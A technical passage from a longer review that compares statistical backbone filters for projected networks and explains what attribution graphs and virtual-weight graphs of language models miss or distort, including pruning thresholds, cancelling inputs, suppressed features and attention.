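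This takes too long for large networks. The stochastic degree sequence model is much faster because it matches the totals only on average. It fills each cell of the table independently, with probability $p_{ik}$ that person $i$ attends event $k$. Two people then share event $k$ with probability $p_{ik}p_{jk}$. Their overlap is a sum of independent yes-or-no outcomes, so it follows the Poisson-binomial distribution, which a computer can evaluate without simulation.

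The probabilities usually come from the bipartite configuration model. It assumes nothing about the table beyond the average totals, which leads to

$$p_{ik} = \frac{x_i y_k}{1 + x_i y_k},$$

with one number $x_i$ for each person and one number $y_k$ for each event. A computer adjusts these numbers until all the expected totals match the real ones. Neal and colleagues compared the results with exact answers for tables small enough to list in full. In one case, three people attend one, one and two events, and the three events have one, one and two participants. Only five tables fit, and the most active person attends the largest event in four of them, a probability of 0.8. The bipartite configuration model gives 0.863. A simpler rule, which multiplies the two totals and divides by the number of ones in the table, gives 1, as if this attendance were certain. The model was also fast, taking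 about 0.026 seconds to compute a million probabilities.

The choice of null model changed the backbone of the trade data described earlier. Saracco and colleagues first used a null model that fixes only the total number of links between countries and products, which produced one connected group of countries and left many raw-material exporters with no links. With the bipartite configuration model, the backbone had separate groups for advanced economies, developing economies and exporters of oil, seafood or tropical crops. These groups make economic sense, which is encouraging, but groups can make sense even when many individual links are wrong.

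### Correcting for many tests

A network of 100 people has 4,950 pairs. Even if no pair had a real tie, testing each one at the 0.05 level could produce almost 250 false links. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00001. This keeps the chance of even one false link at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent.

The strict Bonferroni correction creates hidden edges. The pair with five events each, three of them shared, had a p-value of 0.0006, which no longer passes, so they would have to share four. The correction also requires simulating more random tables, because 1,000 tables can't give a nonzero p-value below 0.001. Reaching 0.00001 takes about 100,000.

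A milder correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false links among those kept. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position $i$ where the p-value is at most $it/M$, where $t$ is the tolerated rate. It keeps that link and every link before it. With $t$ at 0.05, the pair with a p-value of 0.0006 passes if at least 60 of the 4,950 pairs have p-values that low. The standard guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence, so Saracco and colleagues are too broad when they write that the procedure works whether or not the tests are independent. Dividing $t$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/M$, which is about 9 for 4,950 pairs, makes the procedure valid under any dependence.

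The choice of correction for multiple tests can greatly change how many links remain. In *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2010) linked films that had actors in common, which gave 2,902,060 links among 78,686 films. The hypergeometric test kept 205,553 links when they controlled the false discovery rate and 29,281 with the Bonferroni correction. When they randomly rewired the original data, the Bonferroni version kept no links, so noise alone produced no spurious edges, but this check can't show how many real links the correction removed. The function *backbone_from_projection* in Neal's R package makes no correction by default, so users have to remember to apply one.

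### How much the filters disagree

Catalano and Mantegna ran several null models on three datasets, using a significance level of 0.05 with the Bonferroni correction. Their benchmark was the set of links that the fixed degree sequence model keeps. The table shows how many benchmark links were missed by two faster methods, and how many other links those methods added.

| Nodes and what links them | Benchmark links | Configuration model: missed | Configuration model: added | Hypergeometric: missed | Hypergeometric: added |
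|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms with the same gene families | 882 | 278 | 0 | 0 | 1,185 |
| Countries with the same exports | 672 | 381 | 0 | 0 | 860 |
| Ingredients in the same recipes | 373 | 145 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The errors come mostly from the mean and variance of the expected overlap. In the first two datasets, the hypergeometric test puts the mean too low because it ignores how widespread some genes and products are, so ordinary overlaps look exceptional. The bipartite configuration model gets the mean about right, but the totals in its random tables vary, which makes the variance too large and hides some exceptional overlaps. Recipes in the third dataset have similar numbers of ingredients, so ignoring their sizes causes little error. Catalano and Mantegna also combined the mean from the configuration model with the variance from the hypergeometric test. This combination missed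 121 of the organism links and added none. It missed 21 of the trade links and added 100.

Tumminello and colleagues had studied the same organisms but handled widespread genes differently. They grouped gene families by the number of organisms that have them and tested each group separately. At a stricter significance level of 0.01, this method kept 216 of the 2,145 possible links. The method wasn't practical for the films, because the number of films per actor varies so much that the groups would be too small.

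Whether two nodes are linked can depend on whether the null model matches the totals exactly or only on average. Neal and colleagues studied 196 cities and the offices of 100 firms, 26 of which had offices in both Milan and Paris. The p-value of this overlap is 0.0033 under the exact model and 0.0275 under the average one. They test for unusually low overlaps as well as high ones, so the cut-off at each end is 0.025, and only the exact model links Milan and Paris. Of the links that appeared in either backbone, 36% appeared in both. Raising the average model's significance level to 0.12 increased this to 81%, and they recommend 0.13 for general use when people and events both vary in their totals.

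Cimini and colleagues found still larger differences when they linked scientific fields in which the same countries are strong. At the same significance level, four null models kept numbers of links that differed by as much as a factor of ten. Their results agreed much better when the significance level was set separately for each model so that all four kept the same number of links. With about 20% of possible links kept, the models produced nearly the same four groups of fields. Such agreement makes a result less dependent on one model, but all four models fix numbers of links per node, so they could share an error.

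None of these comparisons shows which links are real. Neal and colleagues state that a projection has no "true" backbone, only the backbone that a particular method gives. They did test whether the methods could recover groups built into artificial data. They divided 200 people and 1,000 events into two camps and varied the share of attendance that fell within a camp. They then scored each backbone by its modularity, which measures how much more often links fall within camps than expected by chance. Its maximum for two equal camps is 0.5. When 80% of attendance was within a camp, the fixed degree sequence model and its stochastic version both averaged 0.49, the hypergeometric test averaged 0.39, and a model that fixes only the total number of attendances averaged 0.15. At 65%, the two best models still averaged 0.37. Accounting for both people and events helped considerably, at least for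 finding groups. A filter could still do well on this test while missing many of the links within each camp.

### Filters on graphs of neural networks

No published work appears to have applied a backbone filter to a circuit or an attribution graph. Researchers who draw attribution graphs usually keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, uses cut-offs of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. Some researchers compare whole circuits with random ones, which tests the circuit but not each edge.

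The closest use is on graphs that link features active at the same time. These graphs are true projections, with features in place of people and positions in the data in place of events. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined two models of single-cell data and treated the 32 strongest features at each position as active. It counted how often each pair was active together across 4,056,351 positions, compared the counts with those from randomly permuted data, and kept pairs with a p-value below 0.001. Every position has the same number of active features, so the hypergeometric test's main problem, unequal event sizes, would not arise here.

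With so much data, however, weak associations also pass. Two features that are each active at 1% of positions would coincide at about 406 positions by chance, and 470 coincidences would give a p-value below 0.001. There are also 8 million pairs among 4,000 features, so about 8,000 pairs would pass at 0.001 by chance without further correction. Features can also be active together without one affecting the other.

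*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) tested groups of features instead of single links. It grouped features that tend to be active together and trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction. The classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above what it achieved with random directions, which is strong evidence that direction and joint activity are related. But random directions are an easy null model to beat, and the result doesn't identify which pairs of features are connected.

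Two other papers control the false discovery rate with knockoffs, artificial variables that imitate the correlations of the real ones but have no link of their own to the outcome. The method keeps a real variable only if it outperforms its knockoff. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies this to features, which serve as the nodes of a graph. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to filtering edges, because it also removes weights from small networks. In one application it removed all 13 input weights of one hidden neuron, which effectively deletes the neuron.

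It is unknown how well the disparity filter would work on a neural graph, but its formula suggests some likely errors. One arises because the filter favours nodes with one dominant input, while neural networks often combine several. Suppose a feature is active only when two earlier features are both active, and each supplies half of its input. Each edge then has a p-value of 0.5, so the filter drops either one unless it passes the test at its other end, even though the feature needs both. With $k$ equal inputs, the p-value is $(1 - 1/k)^{k-1}$, which falls towards 0.37 as $k$ grows and never comes near 0.05.

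The filter also needs positive weights, according to the manual page for the R function *disparity*. The function has an option for "signed" backbones, but a negative link in these is one that is weaker than expected, not one with a negative weight. If a feature receives contributions of 5, −4 and 1, the total is 2 and the first edge has a "share" of 250%. Taking absolute values gives more usable shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, but the graph no longer shows that the first two edges mostly cancel.

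Direction is less of a problem, because Serrano and colleagues describe a version that tests a node's incoming and outgoing links separately. Incoming shares make sense in an attribution graph because a feature's incoming edges add up to its total input. Outgoing shares make less sense because a feature's output goes into the residual stream, where every later feature can read all of it. The output is not split among those features the way an airport's passengers are split among routes, so there is no fixed total for the null model to divide.

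A null model for virtual weights would have to start from the directions that features read and write. It should keep the length of each direction, just as the fixed degree sequence model keeps each person's number of events. It should also keep the order of the layers, so that no edge runs backwards. The *backbone_from_projection* function already lets users forbid particular entries in the original table, but it accepts only tables of yes-or-no entries. One suitable way to randomise the weights would be to rotate all the writing directions together, by a random rotation $Q$, before computing the weights:

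$$V^* = RQW^T.$$

This preserves the lengths of the writing and reading directions and the angles within each set, and scrambles only how the two sets line up. For an attribution graph, the null model should also keep the same active features, activation strengths and attention patterns, since these are specific to the prompt.

Even this null model could make too many weights look significant. Suppose a stream has 256 dimensions but most features use only the same 25 of them. Unrelated unit vectors would then have dot products of around $1/\sqrt{25}$, or 0.2. A rotation through all 256 dimensions predicts about 0.06, so typical weights would be more than three times as large as the null model predicts. Heavily used dimensions have the same effect as popular events in the hypergeometric test. A stricter null model would rotate directions only within those dimensions.

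The number of tests is also far greater than in most social networks. The one-layer transformer discussed earlier has 331 million virtual weights, so about 16.5 million would pass at the 0.05 level by chance. With the Bonferroni correction, two unit vectors in a 256-dimensional stream would need a dot product of about 0.4 to pass. The tests also depend on one another because the weights all come from far fewer parameters. If two features write in almost the same direction, a chance alignment with a later feature gives both a false edge.

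A better null model would still test only whether a connection is unlikely by chance, not whether the network uses it. For example, features for basketball and football might write in similar directions, with a dot product of 0.6, and a later feature might read exactly the basketball direction. The weight from football to that later feature would then also be 0.6, well above the Bonferroni cut-off. The p-value would be the same whether the network uses this edge to recognise sport in general or the edge is a side effect of the similarity between the two features.

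A backbone filter can also remove connections that have a large combined effect. Suppose 100 features each add 0.05 to the input of a later feature, which becomes active when its input exceeds 4. Together they add 5 and activate it. If each of the 100 weights is no larger than chance would produce, a filter that tests edges one at a time removes all of them and leaves the later feature with no visible cause.

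## Attribution graphs: what construction and pruning leave out or distort

Pruning removes many connections from an attribution graph. Others are missing even before pruning, because the graph describes a substitute for the model, with parts of the computation held fixed. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method on two models: 18L, a small research model with 18 layers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

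### Building the replacement model

A cross-layer transcoder has a set of features for each layer. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activities of that layer's features are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell).$$

The JumpReLU function keeps a number that exceeds a threshold and turns any other number into zero. Since features can also write to later layers, the transcoder's version of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

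$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the real MLP output, summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for 18L had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

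The replacement model is the original model, 18L, with the transcoder substituted for its MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on passages where 18L predicts the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy cases. The replacement model's top prediction matched 18L's about half the time. Small errors in one layer change the input to the next, so they can build up.

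Since that match is too loose for studying a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. It reuses the attention patterns and residual-stream scaling factors from the original model's run on that prompt, and adds an error node for every token and layer. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder gives 7, the error node supplies 3. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the local model's outputs match the original's only on the given prompt, because another prompt would need different error terms. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show what produced the 3.

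With all this fixed, each edge has the exact weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$ given earlier. The factor $w_{s \to t}$ sums over every route from the source to the target that doesn't pass through another feature. These routes can go through many attention heads, and for a cross-layer feature they also start from every layer it writes to before the target. A single edge can therefore merge many distinct connections.

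Holding the rescaling factor constant also hides some connections. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4, 0), with length 5, and the model divides it by its length before a later feature reads the first number. The reading is 3/5, or 0.6. If another feature adds 12 to the third number, the length rises to 13 and the reading falls to 3/13, or 0.23. The graph has no edge for this effect because the third number affects the reading only through the length, which is held constant. Ameisen and colleagues mention a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that models suppress old information this way, by writing new information at a larger scale. If they are right, attribution graphs leave out a common way for models to discard information.

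### Measuring influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To rank them, Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge weight with its absolute value and divide by the total for the receiving node, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. Squaring $A$ gives the strength of all two-step paths, cubing it gives the three-step paths, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

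$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The series ends after a limited number of terms because edges only run forwards. A node's influence is its entry in $B$ for the output. A graph usually has more than one output node, since it includes the likeliest next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability or there are ten of them. In that case the influence is an average weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

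For example, suppose an output gets 80% of its input from feature X and 20% from an error node. X gets half of its own input from a token in the prompt and half from a second error node. X then has an influence of 0.8, the token has 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the first error node has 0.2, and the second has 0.4.

These numbers give two measures of a graph's quality. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to tokens instead of errors, which is 0.4 here. The completeness score is the average share of each node's immediate inputs that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The output's share is 0.8 and X's is 0.5, with weights of 1 and 0.8, so the completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8, or 0.67. An error anywhere on a path counts against the whole path in the replacement score, but only against one node in the completeness score.

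Completeness and replacement scores can differ widely in real graphs. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder. With per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, completeness was nearly the same at 0.78, but the replacement score was 0.37. Paths through per-layer transcoders tend to be longer, which gives errors more places to enter. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, and report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 for GPT-2 and the small model Llama-3.2-1B. Training transcoders to maximise the replacement score directly gave unstable, noisy results, so they train for low reconstruction error instead.

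Neither score measures whether the graph shows the mechanism the model actually uses. Any graph without error nodes gets 1 on both. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph built from all of a model's own MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1, which is correct because nothing has been replaced. But the transcoder that turned the XOR network into a lookup table would also score 1, because it reproduced both layers perfectly. The scores also don't account for whatever the method holds fixed, so if an answer depends mostly on where the model attends, the graph can score highly without explaining it.

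The choice of nodes affects the score too. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a public set of transcoders for Google's Gemma models beat the models' most active neurons when between 10 and 100 nodes were active per token, but another common type of transcoder did not. Ameisen and colleagues had found that both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders clearly beat neurons. They used different models and a different way of cutting off weak neurons, so the results don't directly conflict, but replacing neurons with transcoders is evidently not always worth the extra source of error.

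### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues prune nodes first, then edges. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then recalculate the influences in the smaller graph and score each edge by multiplying its share of its target node's input by that node's influence. They keep the top edges that together account for about 98% of the total score.

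These percentages only roughly measure how much of the output the graph explains. A path through three features adds to the influence of all three, so a long path is counted several times in the total. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. An example in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source version of the method, uses 80% for nodes but 95% for edges. Two groups studying the same prompt with the same transcoder can therefore produce graphs with different edges.

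At the default settings, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. If edges were spread evenly over pairs of nodes, keeping a tenth of the nodes would leave about a hundredth of the edges, and pruning would then have to delete about four-fifths of those. After pruning, a feature's incoming edges no longer add up to its input.

Ameisen and colleagues tried four pruning settings on the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym for "The International Advanced Security Group". Deleted nodes count as errors in the scores for pruned graphs.

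| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, 30% of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by influence, comes from nodes the reader can't see or interpret. Most of the deleted nodes have little effect individually. Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises completeness by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04. But many weak nodes can have a large effect together, as with the 100 small inputs that a backbone filter would remove one by one. Pruning by influence can also remove such groups, although the completeness score reflects the combined loss.

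### Inputs that cancel

Taking absolute values treats positive and negative edges of the same size as equally important. This keeps strong negative edges in the graph, but a node's measured influence can differ from its net effect because positive and negative effects no longer cancel.

Suppose a feature receives inputs of +10, −9.5 and +0.5. They sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 20, so their shares are 50%, 47.5% and 2.5%. Deleting the +0.5 edge keeps 97.5% of the influence on this feature but halves its input from 1 to 0.5. If the feature is active only when its input exceeds 0.7, it would be inactive without the deleted edge. A reader of the pruned graph would see two large inputs that nearly cancel and have no way to tell why the feature is active.

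Whether pruning would delete this edge depends on the rest of the graph. If the feature has an influence of 0.1 on the output, the edge's score is 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025, which is ranked against the scores of all the other edges. The same edge into a more influential feature might be kept.

Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative. In this example, that would raise the +0.5 edge's share to about 5%, making it slightly safer from pruning. But the −9.5 edge would no longer count, and the +10 edge would seem to account for nearly everything.

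Absolute values can also make a node look important when it has no overall effect. In the earlier example with B = 2A and C = 3B − 6A, the two routes from A to C cancel. If C is an output and A is 1, C receives +6 from B and −6 directly from A, so each edge has a share of one half. B gets all its input from A, so A's influence on C is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the highest possible value, even though changing A doesn't change C. Both edges into C are correct as direct effects, but A's influence score doesn't measure its overall effect on C. Cancellation this complete is probably uncommon, because in tests on real models influence scores correlated with the effects of switching features off.

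### Grouping nodes by hand

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group features with similar roles into "supernodes" and draw a simpler diagram of these groups. In the acronym example, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts and capitalisations. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues group them into one supernode.

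Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge between two groups of features as a weighted average. For each feature in the target group, they add up the normalised inputs from the source group, keeping their signs. They then average over the target group, giving more weight to features that receive more of their input from outside that group. If the target group has two equally weighted features, and one receives +0.4 from the source group while the other receives −0.4, the average is zero and the diagram has no edge between the groups. To avoid this, they try to group features that promote each other and whose effects on later nodes have the same sign.

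Grouping can also create a path that isn't in the full graph. Suppose a group contains features $g_1$ and $g_2$. A token activates only $g_1$, and only $g_2$ affects the output. The diagram shows an edge from the token to the group and another from the group to the output, so the token appears to affect the output through the group, although neither feature connects the two. Projection makes the same kind of error when it joins people who attended the same large event but never met, except that grouping keeps the merged node in the diagram. The error is less likely when all members of a group have the same inputs and outputs.

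The grouping relies on judgement because no single measure of similarity worked. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by the directions they write and by their edges, but neither method produced all the groups they needed. Some features belong together because they respond to similar text, others because they promote similar outputs. For example, a supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce the manual work, but the method starts from a finished graph, so it inherits any errors from the earlier steps.

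Labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for features used in addition by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Using only examples of ordinary text, they had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as refusals, where no complete list of inputs exists. Labels can also be too general. Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no feature was active on all twelve, so a label like "say 'during'" would be too broad for any of the features.

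Ameisen and colleagues chose not to compute completeness scores for these final diagrams, because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that identify a prompt as a maths problem. The companion paper on Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), describes its diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". The researchers chose the groups and labels before they ran perturbation experiments, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. They also estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

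### Where the model directs its attention

Some failures occur because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed. An edge can show that a head carried information from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. If a feature affects the answer only by directing attention, the graph has no edge for that effect. For instance, "National" has almost no influence in the graph for the "DAG" acronym. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the word mainly works by changing attention patterns.

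Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Models do this with induction heads, which find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. The attribution graph correctly shows strong edges from the first "Sally" to the answer. But the model selects "Sally" because it follows "Aunt", and the graph doesn't show this. Earlier methods could explain it, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graph could be seen as a step backwards in this case.

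The missing step is harder to guess in multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, the model answered B because a feature for text after "(B)" was active. That edge is real, but it doesn't explain why the model chose B over A or C. The connection that decides the answer is missing from the graph. Investigating by hand, the researchers found three features that were active on the correct option and crucial to the answer.

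### Suppressed features

Attribution graphs include only active features by default, so they don't show inhibition that succeeds in turning a feature off. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that lead it to decline questions, and features for familiar people or known answers suppress them. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph omits both these features and the inhibitory edges into them.

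Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 because the prompt is a question. If a familiar name contributes −2, the total is 1. If the activation threshold is below 1, the feature is active and the graph can include the −2 edge. If the name contributes −5 instead, the total is −2, so the feature is inactive and the graph leaves out both the feature and the edge, even though this connection is stronger. Taking absolute values of the edge weights doesn't help because the receiving node is missing.

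Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand if they suspect that it matters. Finding one is hard because almost all of the tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, most of them for reasons other than suppression. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at features that were active on either. This works when the researcher can think of the right comparison. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest searching for features that would become active if a single other feature were switched off. That would miss a feature with two suppressors, each strong enough to keep it inactive on its own.

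### Paths that end in errors

Ameisen and colleagues also sent Haiku a request, typed with scrambled letters and random capitals, for a program that searches for passwords, and the model refused. The graph shows features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. Since error nodes have no inputs, readers can't use the graph to trace the refusal back to the part of the request that caused it.

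The transcoder probably did badly because the text is so unlike its training data. Average reconstruction error doesn't reliably reveal such failures, since a transcoder can do well on ordinary text and fail on the prompt being studied. Unlike missing attention and suppressed features, this failure is visible, because it should lower the completeness and replacement scores.

A single missing feature can also break a path. In many models, several layers in a row strengthen the same piece of information, and a per-layer transcoder needs a feature at each step to follow it. If one is missing, the path leads into an error node. A cross-layer transcoder lowers this risk because it merges these repeated steps, as in the Copenhagen example. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

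### Adding attention to the graph

To explain where a head attends, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split its comparison of queries and keys into contributions from pairs of features. Write the residual stream at the query position as a sum of features with activities $a_i$ and directions $u_i$, and at the key position as a sum with activities $b_j$ and directions $v_j$. The head's score for that pair of positions is then

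$$\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \, u_i^T W_{QK} v_j + \text{terms for biases and errors},$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the weights that produce the head's queries and keys. Each term in the sum belongs to one feature at the query position and one at the key position. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 such terms, so Kamath and colleagues list them by size and look at the largest.

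They also need to know which heads carry each edge. This is difficult in the original graphs because an edge can span many layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any one head or around them all, which gives 13 choices per layer. Five layers give 13⁵ (371,293) routes, without counting the different tokens they could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features in the residual stream at every layer, so each edge spans only one layer. They get these features from sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct the activity they receive instead of predicting an MLP's output. The part of an edge that goes through attention is then a sum with one term per head.

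This fills in the missing steps for "Aunt Sally". Some heads first mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt by matching features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of the important heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to the option with active "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

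Kamath and colleagues also found an unexpected mechanism with the extended graphs. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the question says red. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. In both cases, fairly general features on the word "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, and these sources don't explain why the answers differ. But the edges run through different attention heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and the other when it doesn't. The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. A graph that adds all heads together doesn't show which heads carry each edge, so it hides this mechanism.

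Kamath and colleagues gave up some of the original method's advantages. Features' effects through MLPs are no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for small changes around the particular prompt, or may be hard to interpret. They considered substitutes for the attention layers that would have kept these effects linear, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph. Even with their chosen approach, they couldn't fully trace where the "correct answer" features come from, because error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

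The method also explains a head's scores rather than its attention, which the head divides among all positions according to their scores. If "Sally" scores 2 and the only other token scores 0, "Sally" gets 88% of the attention. If the other token's score rises to 2, "Sally" gets 50%, although its own score and the feature pairs that contribute to it haven't changed. Information about the other positions is available, but researchers still have to search it by hand for the tokens that matter.

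Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a more recent tool that replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Attention features become nodes in the graph, and users can see which pairs of features make an attention feature attend to a particular token. The tool is based on work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University and can draw graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. It makes more of the computation visible, but the trained replacement for attention may also copy the original outputs by a different mechanism. This extension has not become standard. CLT-Forge still fixes attention patterns, and Draye and colleagues list explaining them as future work.

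*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further to push most of its attention to zero. Afterward, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads account for 90% of the influence that passes through attention. In one example, five heads were enough where the ordinary model needed more than forty. Far fewer connections have to be merged or pruned as a result. However, the simpler graphs describe the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may use connections that the extra training removed.

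## Connections in the weights that do no work

Researchers would need a great many attribution graphs to learn how a model behaves in general, whereas a graph of virtual weights would cover every prompt at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) treats the virtual weight as the general connection between two transcoder features. A feature of a cross-layer transcoder writes at several layers, so its virtual weight to a later feature is

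$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} w_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot r_t,$$

where $w_s^{\ell}$ is the direction that feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, $r_t$ is the direction that feature $t$ reads, and the sum runs over the layers from $s$ up to the one before $t$. It leaves out anything that attention carries from one token to another.

The model never seems to use some of the strongest edges in such a graph. "Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models", which introduced attribution graphs, reports a test of this on the research model 18L. The researchers took 1,000 features from their graphs of addition problems, computed the virtual weights of all their connections, and recorded which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together.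 For example, a feature that promotes the names of games had some of its largest weights to features with no clear relation to games.

It is unsurprising that most pairs of features are never active together. With 10 million features and 88 active per token, an average feature is active on about 1,300 of the 150 million tokens, and two unrelated features like this would coincide about 0.01 times by chance. It is more surprising when the pair has a large positive weight, because the source pushes the target towards activity every time it is active. The researchers still treat the lack of joint activity as only suggestive evidence, since their sample could have missed the tokens on which a connection matters.

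A toy experiment by Olah and colleagues offers a likely explanation. They trained a small network on two sets of 100 features, where each input activated two features from one set and none from the other. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. Interference between two features does no damage if they never occur together, so training does little to keep the weight between them small.

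### Weighting connections by joint activity

Restricting the graph to a narrow subject avoids much of the problem. When the same researchers looked only at features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, most of the edges made sense. For example, features for adding 6 and 9 fed features for numbers ending in 5. But few subjects have such a complete list of prompts.

For general use, the researchers proposed target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. If $a_i$ is the activity of the source, $a_j$ is the activity of the target and $E$ is an average over many tokens of text, then

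$$V_{ij}^{TWERA} = \frac{E[a_i a_j]}{E[a_j]} \, V_{ij}.$$

TWERA multiplies the weight by the source's average activity, counting each token in proportion to how active the target is. This average is zero for features that are never active together, so the edges between them disappear. A simpler version, expected residual attribution (ERA), also multiplies the weight by the source's average activity, but counts only tokens on which the target is active. TWERA emphasizes tokens on which the target is strongly active because features often respond weakly to things unrelated to their usual meaning. Sorting the game feature's connections by TWERA removed many of the unrelated ones and kept a sensible link to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

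But TWERA can also rank tiny weights highly. Consider three sources with weights of 10, 1 and 0.1 to the same target. The first is never active with the target, the second has an average activity of 0.2 when the target is active, and the third has an average of 5. Their scores are 0, 0.2 and 0.5, so the connection with the smallest weight ranks first. Many extremely small weights in 18L had high TWERA scores.

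Features can be active together simply because they respond to the same topic, in which case the score reflects the text more than the connection. Even if the source and target are unrelated, the fraction equals the source's average activity, $E[a_i]$. A source feature that is active almost everywhere therefore gets a higher score with every target.

TWERA also misses inhibition, as attribution graphs do. If a source always silences its target, the two features are never active together, so TWERA gives the connection a score of zero. Large negative weights in 18L often joined features that were never active together, and joint activity can't be used to tell which of these connections suppress their targets and which do nothing.

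In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) start from the weights instead. They treat a connection between two features as meaningful only if its weight is an outlier, with a cut-off of three standard deviations. This filter is fairly loose. If the weights were normally distributed, about 22 of 16,000 earlier features would pass on the positive side by chance. They use the surviving connections to guess which tokens activate a feature, then run the model on those tokens and keep the ones that do activate it. This check is necessary because the outlying connections don't always hold across contexts. The method works for features that respond to particular words, but not for features that depend on the surrounding text.

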